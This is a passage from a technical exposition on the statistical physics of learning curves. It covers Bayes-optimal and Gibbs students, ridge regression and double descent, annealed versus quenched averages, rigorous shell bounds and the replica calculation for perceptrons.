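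At p = ½ both students are wrong half the time. At p = 0.1 the vote is wrong 10% of the time and the Gibbs student 18%, and the ratio of the Gibbs student's error rate to the vote's tends to 2 as p tends to 0. For the three perceptrons at 120°, p is 1/3 or 2/3 everywhere, so the Gibbs student's error rate is 4/9 and the vote's is 1/3, a ratio of 4/3. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, gives a ratio of √2 for a perceptron with many inputs and many examples per weight.

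### The threshold teacher

Both errors are easy to calculate for the threshold teacher. The cut t and the m inputs are m + 1 independent uniform points on [0, 1], and they divide the interval into m + 2 gaps. The gap lengths all have the same distribution and add up to 1, so each has mean 1/(m + 2). The version space consists of the gaps on either side of t, so its mean length is 2/(m + 2).

Given the data, t is uniform over a version space of length ℓ. For an input inside it, the probability of label 1 rises linearly from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end, so the Bayes-optimal vote changes at the midpoint. Here the best vote is therefore a threshold rule, the halfway cut, and the integral over t already gave its average error as 1/(2(m + 2)). The mean distance from a uniform point to the midpoint is ℓ/4, and averaging this over the data gives the same value. The Gibbs student places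 its cut at a second uniform point, and the mean distance between two such points is ℓ/3. The table also includes the worst cut that still fits the data, which is always at the end of the version space farther from t.

| Cut | Error for a version space of length ℓ | Average error | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (Bayes-optimal) | ℓ/4 | 1/(2(m + 2)) | 0.042 |
| Random point (Gibbs) | ℓ/3 | 2/(3(m + 2)) | 0.056 |
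| Farther end (worst that fits) | 3ℓ/4 | 3/(2(m + 2)) | 0.125 |

Under zero-one loss, the Gibbs student's error is 4/3 of the Bayes-optimal error. Under squared loss, the Bayes-optimal student predicts the probability p that the label is 1, and its expected loss is the integral of p(1 − p) over the version space, which is ℓ/6. For m = 10 this is 0.028. The Gibbs student outputs 0 or 1, so its squared loss equals its error rate of 0.056, exactly twice the Bayes-optimal loss.

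### The linear teacher

With Gaussian weights of variance 1/N and noise of variance σ², the linear teacher has a posterior proportional to

exp( −(N/2) |w|² − Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / (2σ²) ),

which is a Gaussian. The Bayes-optimal student uses the mean of this Gaussian, which is also its peak, so it minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + Nλ |w|²,  with λ = σ².

This procedure is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. In neural networks the penalty is called weight decay. The right penalty strength λ grows with the noise, because noisier labels are weaker evidence for moving away from the prior. If the signal in the labels had variance S instead of 1, the right λ would be σ²/S.

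For the linear teacher, let G be the excess squared error alone, so that the full expected loss is σ² + G. With inputs of unit variance, G is the trace of the posterior covariance matrix C, and the formula for the posterior gives

C⁻¹ = N·I + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ/σ².

Multiplying both sides by C and taking the trace turns this into

N = N·tr C + Σᵢ xᵢᵀC xᵢ/σ².

The quantity xᵢᵀC xᵢ is the student's remaining variance about the teacher's output at the training input xᵢ. Without the i-th example, that variance would be G, as at any fresh input, since one example out of m makes no difference when N is large. Seeing a label with noise variance σ² reduces a Gaussian variance of G to Gσ²/(G + σ²). Substituting this for each of the m examples and dividing by N gives 1 = G + αG/(σ² + G), or

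G = 1/(1 + α/(σ² + G)).

The formula is the same as if the student measured each weight on its own, α times, with noise of variance σ² + G. An example does carry information about any one weight, but the student's uncertainty about all the others acts as additional noise. The equation is quadratic in G, and its positive solution is

G = ½ ( 1 − α − σ² + √((1 − α − σ²)² + 4σ²) ).

In *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, Sollich derives an equivalent formula for any λ by adding examples one at a time and tracking how the trace of a matrix changes. The derivation also shows that this trace is self-averaging.

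Unregularised least squares has no penalty and needs no knowledge of the noise. With more examples than weights, its excess error is σ²/(α − 1). With fewer, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the usual convention is to take the shortest, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. Its excess error is then

1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α).

Krogh and Hertz had found the 1 − α for noiseless labels: the m inputs span only a fraction α of the directions in weight space, and the student learns nothing about the others. The remaining term comes from fitting the noise. For σ² = 0.1 the excess errors are:

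| α | Bayes-optimal (ridge, λ = σ²) | Gibbs | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.574 | 1.148 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.540 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.169 | 0.1 |

At α = 0.5, the Gibbs student has a higher excess error than a student that always predicts 0, whose excess error is 1. The Gibbs student has the correct posterior, but sampling from it adds more to its error than ignoring the prior and the noise adds to the error of least squares.

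These values are for infinite N. Sollich also calculated the leading correction for finite N and concluded that the limit can be a good guide for systems with a few tens or hundreds of weights. For example, least squares with 20 weights and 40 examples has an exact average excess of 0.105, compared with 0.1 in the limit. The correction is largest when λ is small and α is close to 1.

### The peak at α = 1

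In the least-squares column, more examples can increase the excess error. With σ² = 0.1, the error starts at 1, falls to 0.53 at α = 0.68, then rises, passing 1 again at α = 0.9 and diverging at α = 1. It then falls again, returning to 1 at α = 1.1. A student with 1,000 weights would therefore do worse with 950 examples than with none. This pattern is now known as double descent.

The cause lies in directions of weight space along which the training inputs barely vary. Each eigenvalue a of the matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ/N measures how much the inputs vary along the corresponding eigenvector. When the examples outnumber the weights, least squares recovers the teacher's component along that eigenvector with a mean squared error of σ²/a, because it divides by a however small a is. For large N, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)². At α = 2 the smallest is 0.17, so least squares amplifies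 the noise variance about sixfold in that direction. At α = 1.1 the smallest is 0.0024 and the amplification is about 420-fold, and at α = 1 the lower limit reaches zero.

Well below α = 1, the student also fits every label exactly, noise included, but many weight vectors do this and it takes the shortest. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains the second descent for a fixed training set and a growing number of weights. With more weights, the student can spread the fit over more of them, so the shortest solution gets shorter and varies less with the noise. In the simplest case, with equally strong inputs and a realizable teacher, the paper finds that the error with more weights than examples stays above the minimum it reaches with fewer weights than examples.

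Ridge regression removes the peak. With a penalty λ, the error along a direction with eigenvalue a is

(λ² + σ²a)/(a + λ)².

The λ² term comes from shrinking the teacher's component, and the σ²a term comes from the noise. The derivative with respect to λ has the sign of λ − σ², so for every a the minimum is at λ = σ², where the error is σ²/(a + σ²), which never exceeds 1. Krogh and Hertz derived the optimal penalty this way in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* and noted that it doesn't depend on the eigenvalues after averaging over teachers. Their calculation only compares penalties with one another, whereas the Bayesian argument shows that no other procedure has a lower average error when the teacher's weights are Gaussian.

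Bayes-optimality also rules out a peak in the learning curve without any calculation. Grossman and colleagues used a refinement argument to show that more examples never raise a Bayes-optimal student's ordinary error, so a rising learning curve is a sign that the student is using its data badly. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, from 2020, proves a related result, that the error of optimally tuned ridge regression falls steadily as the sample grows when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The paper leaves open whether this extends to Gaussian inputs with unequal variances. The refinement argument covers such inputs if the error is averaged over teachers with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, but it doesn't cover a single fixed teacher.

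Krogh and Hertz also tried weight decay on a network that learned to pronounce English words. The network had a hidden layer and about 8,400 weights. They trained it on 400 to 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error and lowered the share of wrong phonemes by a smaller proportion. Their theory extends to such networks only when the student is already close to the teacher, where the network is nearly linear in its weights.

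Stopping training early has an effect similar to that of a penalty. Gradient descent learns each direction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the weakly probed directions that cause the peak are also the slowest to learn. The time to learn the slowest one grows as 1/(1 − √α)². A student that stops sooner leaves its weights along these directions near their starting value of zero. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) analyzes this for large linear networks at a fixed ratio of examples to weights, where the best stopping time grows roughly as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

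### Thirty years before the name

Physicists solved the linear model around 1990. Sollich credits the central matrix calculation to Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson (1989) and to Manfred Opper (1989), who used different methods. Krogh and Hertz worked out how the student learns over time in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992), and found that the transition to perfect generalisation occurs at α = 1 for noiseless examples. The name "double descent" came from a 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, who plotted error against the number of parameters for a fixed training set and found the peak in random forests and neural networks as well as in linear models.

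In their letter *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) objected that others had observed double descent earlier. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier had shown it in simulations in 1989, using a student that fitted yes-or-no labels with the least-squares solution of smallest norm. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings and infinite N, that this student's error starts to fall as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000 Robert Duin found similar curves on real data, with error as a function of the number of features. He and Marina Skurichina had already shown that at α = 1, adding purely random features to the inputs could improve the predictions.

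Loog and colleagues also note that not every student has the peak. Opper and colleagues had included the perceptron of optimal stability, which separates the two labels by the widest possible margin and is closely related to the support vector machine. This perceptron's error falls steadily with α.

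## Counting the students that still fit the data: the annealed approximation

The linear teacher has an exact solution because its posterior is Gaussian. A perceptron's labels are yes or no, and its posterior covers an irregular region with no similar formula. For noiseless labels, we can get a simple first estimate of the prediction error by counting how many students at each error rate agree with all m examples.

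Let g be the fraction of inputs on which a student disagrees with the teacher. The student agrees with one random example with probability 1 − g, and with all m examples with probability (1 − g)ᵐ. If Ω₀(g) students have error rate g at the start, the average number left after m examples is

Ωₘ(g) = Ω₀(g) · (1 − g)ᵐ.

The two factors work against each other, because bad students are far more numerous than good ones but each is less likely to survive. For a binary perceptron with 100 weights and 100 examples, the numbers are:

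| Weights that differ from the teacher's | Students | Error rate | Chance of fitting all 100 examples | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 20% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,900 |
| 25 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 600,000 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 50% | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.08 |

The teacher always fits the data, but on average several million other students do too, most of them with error rates around one third. With 200 examples, the expected number of other students that fit the data is 0.00024.

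In a large system the number of students at error rate g grows exponentially with N, so we can write Ω₀(g) = exp(N·s(g)). On average, exp(N[s(g) + α ln(1 − g)]) of these students fit all the examples. Physicists call s(g) the entropy and −α ln(1 − g) the energy, which is the amount that having to fit the examples subtracts from the bracket. When N is large, nearly all of the total over all g comes from the g that maximizes the bracket. The annealed approximation takes this g as the error rate of the Gibbs student, which draws its rule at random from the students that fit all the examples.

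### Quenched and annealed averages

The annealed approximation uses the average number of students that still fit the data instead of the number that a typical training set leaves. For noiseless labels, the partition function Z is the share of the prior that still fits the data, also called the Gardner volume. The quenched average takes ln Z for each training set and then averages. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of deep networks, describes the annealed average as a change of order, averaging over the data first and the weights afterwards. This gives the logarithm of the average Z.

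Zdeborová and Krzakala give an example in which the quenched and annealed averages differ. Suppose Z is e⁻ᴺ for one data set in N and e⁻²ᴺ for all the others. With N = 100, the quenched average of ln Z per weight is −1.99, close to the value of −2 for 99 data sets in 100. The annealed value is −1.05, because the one remaining data set contributes about 10⁴¹ times as much to the mean of Z as the other 99 together. As N grows, the quenched value tends to −2 and the annealed value to −1, a factor of two apart.

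The logarithm is concave, so the annealed value is never below the quenched one. The annealed approximation therefore never underestimates the surviving share. Zdeborová and Krzakala note that the inequality is very useful for proving theorems, even where the approximation is poor.

If the random interactions in a magnet change as quickly as the spins do, averaging over both together is physically correct, and physicists call the disorder annealed. Training examples stay fixed during learning, so they are quenched disorder and call for the quenched average. The annealed average weights each training set by the volume of students that still fit it, which gives too much influence to uninformative training sets. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) uses the quenched average for a quantum version of the perceptron, taking the logarithm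 of the version-space volume for each fixed training set before averaging over teachers and inputs.

### The spherical perceptron

For the spherical perceptron the count becomes a volume. Students with overlap R form a slice of the sphere whose radius is √(1 − R²) times that of the full sphere. In N dimensions the volume of the slice grows as the N-th power of its radius, to leading order. Since R = cos(πg), this gives

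s(g) = ln sin(πg) nats.

The entropy is largest at g = ½, where almost all students are, and it falls without limit as g approaches 0. The annealed error maximises ln sin(πg) + α ln(1 − g), and setting the derivative to zero gives

π cot(πg) = α/(1 − g).

At small g the left side is close to 1/g and the right side is close to α, so g ≈ 1/α. Solving the full equation gives an error rate of 35% at α = 1, 15.5% at α = 5, 8.9% at α = 10 and 0.99% at α = 100. The exact curve also falls as 1/α, but with a constant more than a third smaller (an exercise in Kühn's course *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, 2024), so the annealed approximation overestimates the amount of data needed to reach a given error.

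Engel and Van den Broeck open their textbook with a simulation on this scale. They trained a perceptron with 20 inputs to identify the larger of two ten-digit binary numbers, and averaged the error over 1,000 random training sets. The error was already small after a few hundred examples, although there are about a million possible inputs. In the annealed formula, the error depends only on the ratio of examples to weights, which suggests why the number of possible inputs doesn't matter. With 200 examples and 20 weights, this ratio, the load, is 10.

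### A rigorous bound from error shells

The bound that Haussler and colleagues prove for the whole version space of a finite class is a rigorous form of this counting argument.

They begin with the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that some student with an error rate above g survives is therefore at most

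Σ (1 − g_h)ᵐ, summed over all students h with g_h > g.

The standard next step is to replace every g_h by g and the number of terms by the size of the whole class, |F|. This gives the cardinality bound, which says that with probability 1 − δ, every surviving student has an error rate of at most ln(|F|/δ)/m. The step is simple but makes the bound loose, because it treats a student that is wrong half the time as if its error rate were only just above the limit. For the perceptron with 100 binary weights and 200 examples, the cardinality bound limits the error rate to 36% at 95% confidence. But the original sum is 0.00024, so the teacher is the only survivor with probability above 99.9%.

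Haussler and colleagues keep the sum and group the students into shells of equal error. If shell j contains Qⱼ students with error rate gⱼ, the sum becomes Σ Qⱼ(1 − gⱼ)ᵐ over the shells with gⱼ > g.

To study large N, they count the examples m in units of a scaling function t(N), and hold α = m/t(N) fixed as N grows. For perceptrons, t(N) = N. For the monotone conjunctions, where about log₂N examples can be enough, the right choice is t(N) = log N. A poor choice gives a trivial result, either no learning or immediate perfect learning.

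They also need an entropy bound, a continuous function s(g) that is at least (ln Qⱼ)/t(N) in every shell once N is large enough. Each term of the sum is then at most

exp( t(N) · [s(g) + α ln(1 − g)] ).

Let g* be the largest g at which the curves s(g) and the energy −α ln(1 − g) cross. Beyond g* the energy exceeds s(g), so the exponent is negative and every term shrinks exponentially as t(N) grows. If the number of shells grows more slowly than the terms shrink, the sum beyond g* tends to zero, and with probability approaching 1 no surviving student has an error rate noticeably above g*. Perceptrons easily meet this condition because they have only N + 1 shells.

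More examples make the energy curve steeper, which moves the crossing to the left. The shape of s(g) determines how it moves. If s(g) is constant, the crossing moves smoothly and the error falls roughly as 1/α. If s(g) has a single hump, the energy curve can rise above the whole hump at some critical load, and the bound then drops suddenly. With several humps there can be several drops, but a small hump may have no effect on the learning curve, because the examples needed to eliminate a larger group of worse students also eliminate the smaller group.

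Near g = 0, the energy is close to the straight line αg. If the entropy there behaves as gʸ with y above 1, the line lies above it once α is large enough, and the error bound jumps to zero. If y is between 0 and 1, the bound falls as α^(−1/(1 − y)), which is 1/α² for y = ½. The VC bound for a realizable teacher always falls as 1/m, apart from logarithms, so it can't reproduce either behaviour.

Haussler and colleagues also show that s(g) alone can't give a much tighter bound. For almost any entropy curve that is zero at both ends, they construct an artificial class of rules with that entropy. In this class, there is a nonvanishing probability that some surviving student has an error rate as high as the point where s(g), in bits, crosses 2αg. This error rate is close to the upper bound.

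### The binary perceptron

The shells of the binary perceptron are the groups of "N choose j" students that differ from the teacher in j weights. That number is at most exp(N·H(j/N)), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a biased coin in nats. Since the overlap is 1 − 2j/N = cos(πg), j/N equals sin²(πg/2), and the entropy bound is

s(g) = H(sin²(πg/2)).

This curve is a single hump, zero at g = 0 and largest at g = ½. For the bound to reach zero, the energy has to exceed the entropy at every g above 0, so α must be larger than the maximum of s(g)/(−ln(1 − g)). The maximum is 1.448, at an error rate of about 25%. The bound on the error of the worst surviving student is:

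| Load α | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 43% |
| 1.4 | 32% |
| just below 1.448 | 25% |
| above 1.448 | 0 |

Beyond α = 1.448, any algorithm that finds a student consistent with the data therefore finds the teacher exactly, with probability approaching 1 as N grows. Gardner and Derrida had already found this threshold, and Haussler and colleagues added a bound for the rest of the curve. Below the threshold, the entropy and energy curves also cross at a second point, to the left of g*. With high probability, no student except the teacher has an error rate below that point and still fits the data. At α = 1 the point is at 8.5%, so every other student that fits the data has an error rate between 8.5% and 50%. Even just before the transition, no nearly correct student other than the teacher fits the data.

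*Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) explains why the spherical perceptron doesn't jump as the binary one does by comparing the two near g = 0. The binary entropy is about −(π²/2)·g² ln g, which is much smaller than the energy αg, so the energy always dominates close enough to the teacher. For the spherical perceptron, the logarithm in the entropy changes so steeply near g = 0 that entropy minus energy is always largest at a positive g.

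The older cardinality and VC bounds for this class fall roughly as N/m. They guarantee perfect generalisation only once they drop below the smallest nonzero error, that of a student with one wrong weight, which is about 0.64/√N. This takes a number of examples proportional to N^(3/2). For 10,000 weights, the cardinality bound requires about 1.1 million examples, while the shell bound requires about 14,500.

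### What the bound assumes

The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, and a jump in a bound doesn't prove a jump in the true curve. The replica method puts the true transition of the Gibbs student at α = 1.245, so the shell bound overestimates the number of examples needed by about 16%.

The excess comes from ignoring correlations. The union bound is exact only if no two students can survive together, and Haussler and colleagues point out that the survivals of similar students are often positively correlated. Take two binary students that each disagree with the teacher on a quarter of inputs and with each other on a third, as is typical of two such students when N is large. The chance that both agree with the teacher on a random example is 58.3%, compared with 56.3% if their mistakes were independent. Over 1,000 examples, this difference multiplies the chance that both survive by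 about 6 × 10¹⁵. Students are more likely to err on inputs close to the teacher's plane, so when a training set happens to contain few such inputs, many students survive together. Between α = 1.245 and 1.448, a typical training set leaves only the teacher, but rare ones leave so many wrong students that the average number is exponentially large, as in the comparison of quenched and annealed averages.

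The restriction to finite classes is more serious. For the spherical perceptron, the sum has infinitely many terms and diverges. To avoid this, Haussler and colleagues suggest choosing a finite set of students such that every rule in the class disagrees with at least one of them on at most a fraction γ of inputs. A smaller γ puts some student closer to the teacher but leaves more students to eliminate, and the best γ balances the two. They concede that an algorithm that does this may be impossible to implement, and they regard the infinite case as unfinished.

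Computing s(g) also requires knowing the input distribution and, for rules such as the monotone conjunctions, the teacher. The VC dimension is much easier to obtain because it depends only on the class of rules. Haussler and colleagues call their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive" because it explains the shapes that learning curves can have, but a practitioner usually can't calculate s(g) for real data.

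### The high-temperature limit

So far a single mistake has eliminated a student. If training tolerates mistakes, a student that makes k of them keeps a weight of exp(−βk), where 1/β is the temperature. One random example multiplies a student's weight by 1 with probability 1 − g and by exp(−β) with probability g. The average weight after m examples is therefore

[1 − g(1 − e^(−β))]ᵐ,

which becomes (1 − g)ᵐ at zero temperature.

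At very high temperature β is close to 0 and each example has hardly any effect, so the student needs a number of examples proportional to 1/β to learn anything. The limit therefore keeps a = αβ fixed. The average weight is then exp(−N·a·g). Nearly every training set gives this same weight, because with so many examples each student's share of mistakes is almost exactly g. Fluctuations in βk add a term that, divided by N, is proportional to β and so vanishes. The quenched and annealed averages therefore agree, which makes the annealed approximation exact.

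The student's error rate now minimises a·g − s(g). For the spherical perceptron this gives

g = arctan(π/a)/π,

which is again close to 1/a when a is large. The binary perceptron still jumps to perfect generalisation, from an error rate of about 30%, at a ≈ 1.7. With β = 0.01, that is 170 examples per weight.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991), in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, checked both approximations against Monte Carlo simulations of perceptrons with discrete weights. The predictions were quantitatively accurate at high temperature and qualitatively correct at low temperature. With yes-or-no outputs, the student jumped to perfect generalisation at every temperature. With linear outputs, it jumped only at low temperatures, to good but imperfect generalisation, and the error then fell exponentially.

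### Rules that no student can reproduce

The longer 1992 paper, *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, compares both approximations with the replica theory of several perceptrons. The approximations are very good for realizable rules but generally fail to predict the shape of the learning curve for unrealizable ones.

A short calculation shows how the annealed average goes wrong. Suppose the best student in the class disagrees with 10% of the labels. With enough data it will also make mistakes on 10% of the training examples. In the annealed calculation, the expected share of training mistakes is

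g·e^(−β) / [1 − g(1 − e^(−β))].

For g = 0.1 and β = 2.2, this is only 1.2%, and at zero temperature it is 0, however many examples there are. The annealed average gives most of its weight to rare training sets that the student happens to fit well. This matters less for a realizable rule, because the teacher fits every training set.

The 1992 paper reports two more signs that the fixed randomness of the examples matters for unrealizable rules. Raising the training temperature can lower the error on new inputs, and the students can enter spin-glass phases.

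The rigorous bound also extends to unrealizable rules. A student now survives if no other student makes fewer training mistakes, and Haussler and colleagues can only bound the probability of this. They consider a teacher whose weights are all +1, and students that must have at least a certain fraction of weights equal to −1. If the best such student has an error rate above about 1.2%, their bound no longer contains any jump. Forcing about one weight in 2,700 to be wrong is enough to reach that error rate. The 1.2% threshold depends on a general-purpose estimate of the survival probability, and a sharper estimate could change it.

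Work on deep networks still uses the annealed count. *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines* (2017) multiplies the initial volume of networks at each error rate by (1 − g)ᵐ to study how examples narrow down the functions a deep network can compute. According to the paper, the method may fail for unrealizable rules but should give qualitatively correct results here, because the rule is a reference network of the same kind as the networks being studied, and so is realizable.

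## The replica method and the exact learning curve of the perceptron

Calculating an exact learning curve requires averaging ln Z over teachers and training sets, which is called the quenched average. The replica method is a trick for computing this average, borrowed from the theory of spin glasses. For the perceptron, it reduces a problem with N unknown weights to a single equation for the overlap R.

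### From one student to n copies

Take the spherical perceptron with noiseless labels and a matched student, so that Z is the share of the sphere that agrees with all m labels. Powers of Z are easier to average than its logarithm. For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the probability that n students drawn independently from the prior all agree with the labels. The two averages are related by

E ln Z = lim (1/n) ln E Zⁿ,  as n goes to 0.

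Suppose Z is ½ for half of all training sets and ⅛ for the rest. The average of ln Z is then −1.386. The quantity (1/n) ln⟨Zⁿ⟩, where ⟨·⟩ is the average over training sets, approaches this value as n goes to 0. It is −1.163 at n = 1, −1.362 at n = 0.1 and −1.384 at n = 0.01.

In a real problem we can compute E Zⁿ only for positive integers n. The replica method finds a formula that holds for these values and then lets n go to 0 in it, as if n were continuous. Nothing guarantees in general that this is valid. The method also takes N to infinity before n to 0, which is the wrong order. Replica results were therefore treated as predictions until mathematicians proved them by other means.

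Let w⁰ be the teacher and w¹ to wⁿ the students. Each weight vector w labels an input x by the sign of its field u = w·x/√N. Since the inputs are Gaussian, the n + 1 fields are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between any two is the overlap of their weight vectors. The probability P(Q) that all n + 1 vectors give x the same label therefore depends only on the matrix Q of overlaps. The examples are independent, so the probability for a training set of m examples is P(Q)ᵐ. Averaging over the inputs removes the individual examples from the calculation, but it couples the students, which began as independent draws, because they all have to agree with the same labels.

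**Collect the overlaps.** Many sets of n + 1 vectors have the same Q. On a sphere in N dimensions their volume is (det Q)^(N/2) to leading order, so

E Zⁿ ≈ ∫ dQ exp( N [ ½ ln det Q + α ln P(Q) ] ),

and for large N the Q with the largest bracket dominates. Physicists call the first term entropic and the second energetic. With n = 1 there is a single overlap, det Q is 1 − R², and P(Q) is 1 − arccos(R)/π. The bracket is then exactly the one in the annealed approximation, which is the replica calculation stopped at n = 1.

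For larger n the matrix Q contains n(n + 1)/2 unknown overlaps. Replica symmetry is the assumption that relabelling the students changes nothing, so every pair of students has overlap q and every student has overlap R with the teacher. For a matched student the Nishimori identity also gives q = R, so the teacher is equivalent to one more student. Then Q has ones on the diagonal and R everywhere else, and its determinant is (1 − R)ⁿ(1 + nR).

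We can now write each field as √R·t + √(1 − R)·z, where all copies share the Gaussian number t and each has its own z. Given t, each copy has a positive field with probability Φ(γt), independently of the others, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and γ = √(R/(1 − R)). Hence

P = 2 ∫Dt Φ(γt)ⁿ⁺¹,

where ∫Dt stands for the average over t.

**Let n go to 0.** At n = 0 both terms in the bracket vanish, because the teacher always agrees with itself. The part proportional to n gives the answer:

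(1/N) E ln Z = max over R of { ½[ln(1 − R) + R] + 2α ∫Dt Φ(γt) ln Φ(γt) }.

The first term falls from 0 towards minus infinity as R approaches 1, since few vectors lie close to the teacher. The second rises from −α ln 2 to 0, since students close to the teacher are more likely to fit the labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives the saddle-point equation

R/√(1 − R) = (α/π) ∫Dt exp(−Rt²/2) / Φ(√R·t),

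which a computer solves at once. At α = 1, for instance, R = 0.486.

Schottky and Krey (1997), in *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons*, derive a more general formula that keeps q and R separate and allows for noise. It reduces to the expression above when q = R and the labels are noiseless. Keeping q and R separate matters when the student's assumptions are wrong, in which case replica symmetry can also fail. Zhong (2023), in *Non-Equilibrium Physics*, goes through the steps for random labels, where there is no teacher. An appendix to *Generalisation and the Risk--Entropy Curve* (2022) goes through them with a teacher, for readers who don't know spin glasses.

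### The learning curves

The Gibbs student's error rate is arccos(R)/π. For large N, the Bayes-optimal student's majority vote matches the output of a perceptron whose weights are the posterior mean ⟨w⟩. The teacher's overlap with each posterior sample is R on average, so its inner product with ⟨w⟩, divided by N, is also R. Two independent samples have the same overlap R, so the length of ⟨w⟩ is √R times the teacher's. The normalized overlap between the teacher and ⟨w⟩ is therefore R/√R = √R, and the Bayes-optimal error is arccos(√R)/π. The same relation between the two errors holds for binary weights, as *Bayes-optimal performance in a discrete space* notes.

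| α | Bayes-optimal | Gibbs | Hebb rule | Annealed estimate for Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 33.8% | 28.6% | 35% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 11.8% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 6.2% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 0.62% | 4.0% | 0.99% |

For large α, R approaches 1 and the integral in the saddle-point equation approaches 2.264, so √(1 − R) ≈ π/(2.264α). The Gibbs error is then √(2(1 − R))/π ≈ 0.625/α, and the Bayes-optimal error is √(1 − R)/π ≈ 0.442/α.

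The ratio of √2 between them follows from Pythagoras' theorem. In many dimensions, the teacher and a random member of the version space lie at the same distance from the posterior mean, in nearly perpendicular directions. They are therefore √2 times as far from each other as either is from the mean. When R is close to 1, a student's error rate is proportional to its distance from the teacher.

In practice one would rather train a single perceptron than poll the whole version space. For the maximum-margin perceptron, Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, quote an error of 0.5005/α at large α, 13% above the optimum. They also derive a cost function, different for each α, whose minimum is the Bayes-optimal perceptron. They minimised it by gradient descent, and the error extrapolated to infinite N agreed with the replica theory. The variance of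 the error between runs vanished as N grew, as self-averaging requires. They found that the Bayes-optimal perceptron lies close to the boundary of the version space, whereas the maximum-margin perceptron lies at its centre.

The Hebb rule is much cruder. It adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and uses the sum as the weight vector. Each example contributes √(2/π) on average along the teacher's direction, and random noise of variance 1 in each of the other N − 1 directions. After m examples the signal has length m√(2/π) and the noise √(mN), so the tangent of the angle between student and teacher is √(π/(2α)). The error rate is therefore

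arctan(√(π/(2α)))/π ≈ 1/√(2πα) ≈ 0.40/√α for large α.

The Hebb student needs four times as many examples to halve its error, while the other students need twice as many. But it does well with little data. At α = 1 it has a lower error than the Gibbs student, even though it may get some of the training labels wrong, because a sum over all the examples is a better guess at the teacher than a random point in a large version space.

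### The jump in the binary perceptron

If the teacher's weights are all +1 or −1, only the entropic term changes. It becomes

min over r of { E ln cosh(r + √r·z) − r(1 + R)/2 },

where z is a standard Gaussian number. At R = 1 this equals −ln 2, because the teacher alone makes up a share 2⁻ᴺ of the prior. In the spherical model a single point has no volume, so the entropic term runs to minus infinity there.

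The binary model can therefore have two competing maxima. One is at R = 1 and has the value −ln 2 regardless of the number of examples. The other is at a smaller R and corresponds to the many students that fit the data but differ from the teacher. This second maximum starts out higher and falls as examples rule out these students. The two maxima are equal at α = 1.245, where the second is at R ≈ 0.69. Above this α, the teacher is typically the only student that fits the data. At the threshold, the Gibbs student's error drops from about 26% to zero and the Bayes-optimal student's from about 19% to zero, which is a first-order transition. The annealed count gave a threshold of 1.448.

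Published values differ slightly. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives 1.249, while older work and *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) give 1.245. Solving the equations above numerically gives 1.2447.

A yes-or-no label gives at most one bit, so no method could bring the threshold below α = 1, whatever rule turns w·x into a label. For given inputs, m labels can form at most 2ᵐ different sequences, so a procedure can output at most 2ᵐ of the 2ᴺ teachers and succeeds with probability at most 2ᵐ⁻ᴺ. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, this bound is about 10⁻³⁰.

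The perceptron needs about a quarter more examples than this limit because its labels become more predictable as the student learns. The first label gives one bit of information about the teacher, but just before the jump the student can predict most labels, so a new one gives only about 0.57 bits.

### A proof of the formula

Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for a broad class of models in 2017 and published the journal version in 2019. Their theorem covers any teacher whose label depends on the input only through w·x, possibly with noise, when the weights are independent draws from a known prior. The student must be matched to the teacher, and the input components must be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, but they don't have to be Gaussian.

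For weights of variance 1, the theorem states that

(1/N) ln Z → max over q, min over r, of { ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2 }.

The quantity on the left is the free entropy, the free energy per weight with its sign reversed. Each of the functions ψ and Ψ belongs to a problem with one unknown number:

- ψ(r) is the free entropy of a single weight X that the student sees through Gaussian noise, as √r·X + Z. The larger r is, the clearer the view.
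- Ψ(q) is the free entropy of a single label. The label depends on the field √q·V + √(1 − q)·W, where the student knows V and not W. The larger q is, the more of the field the student knows.

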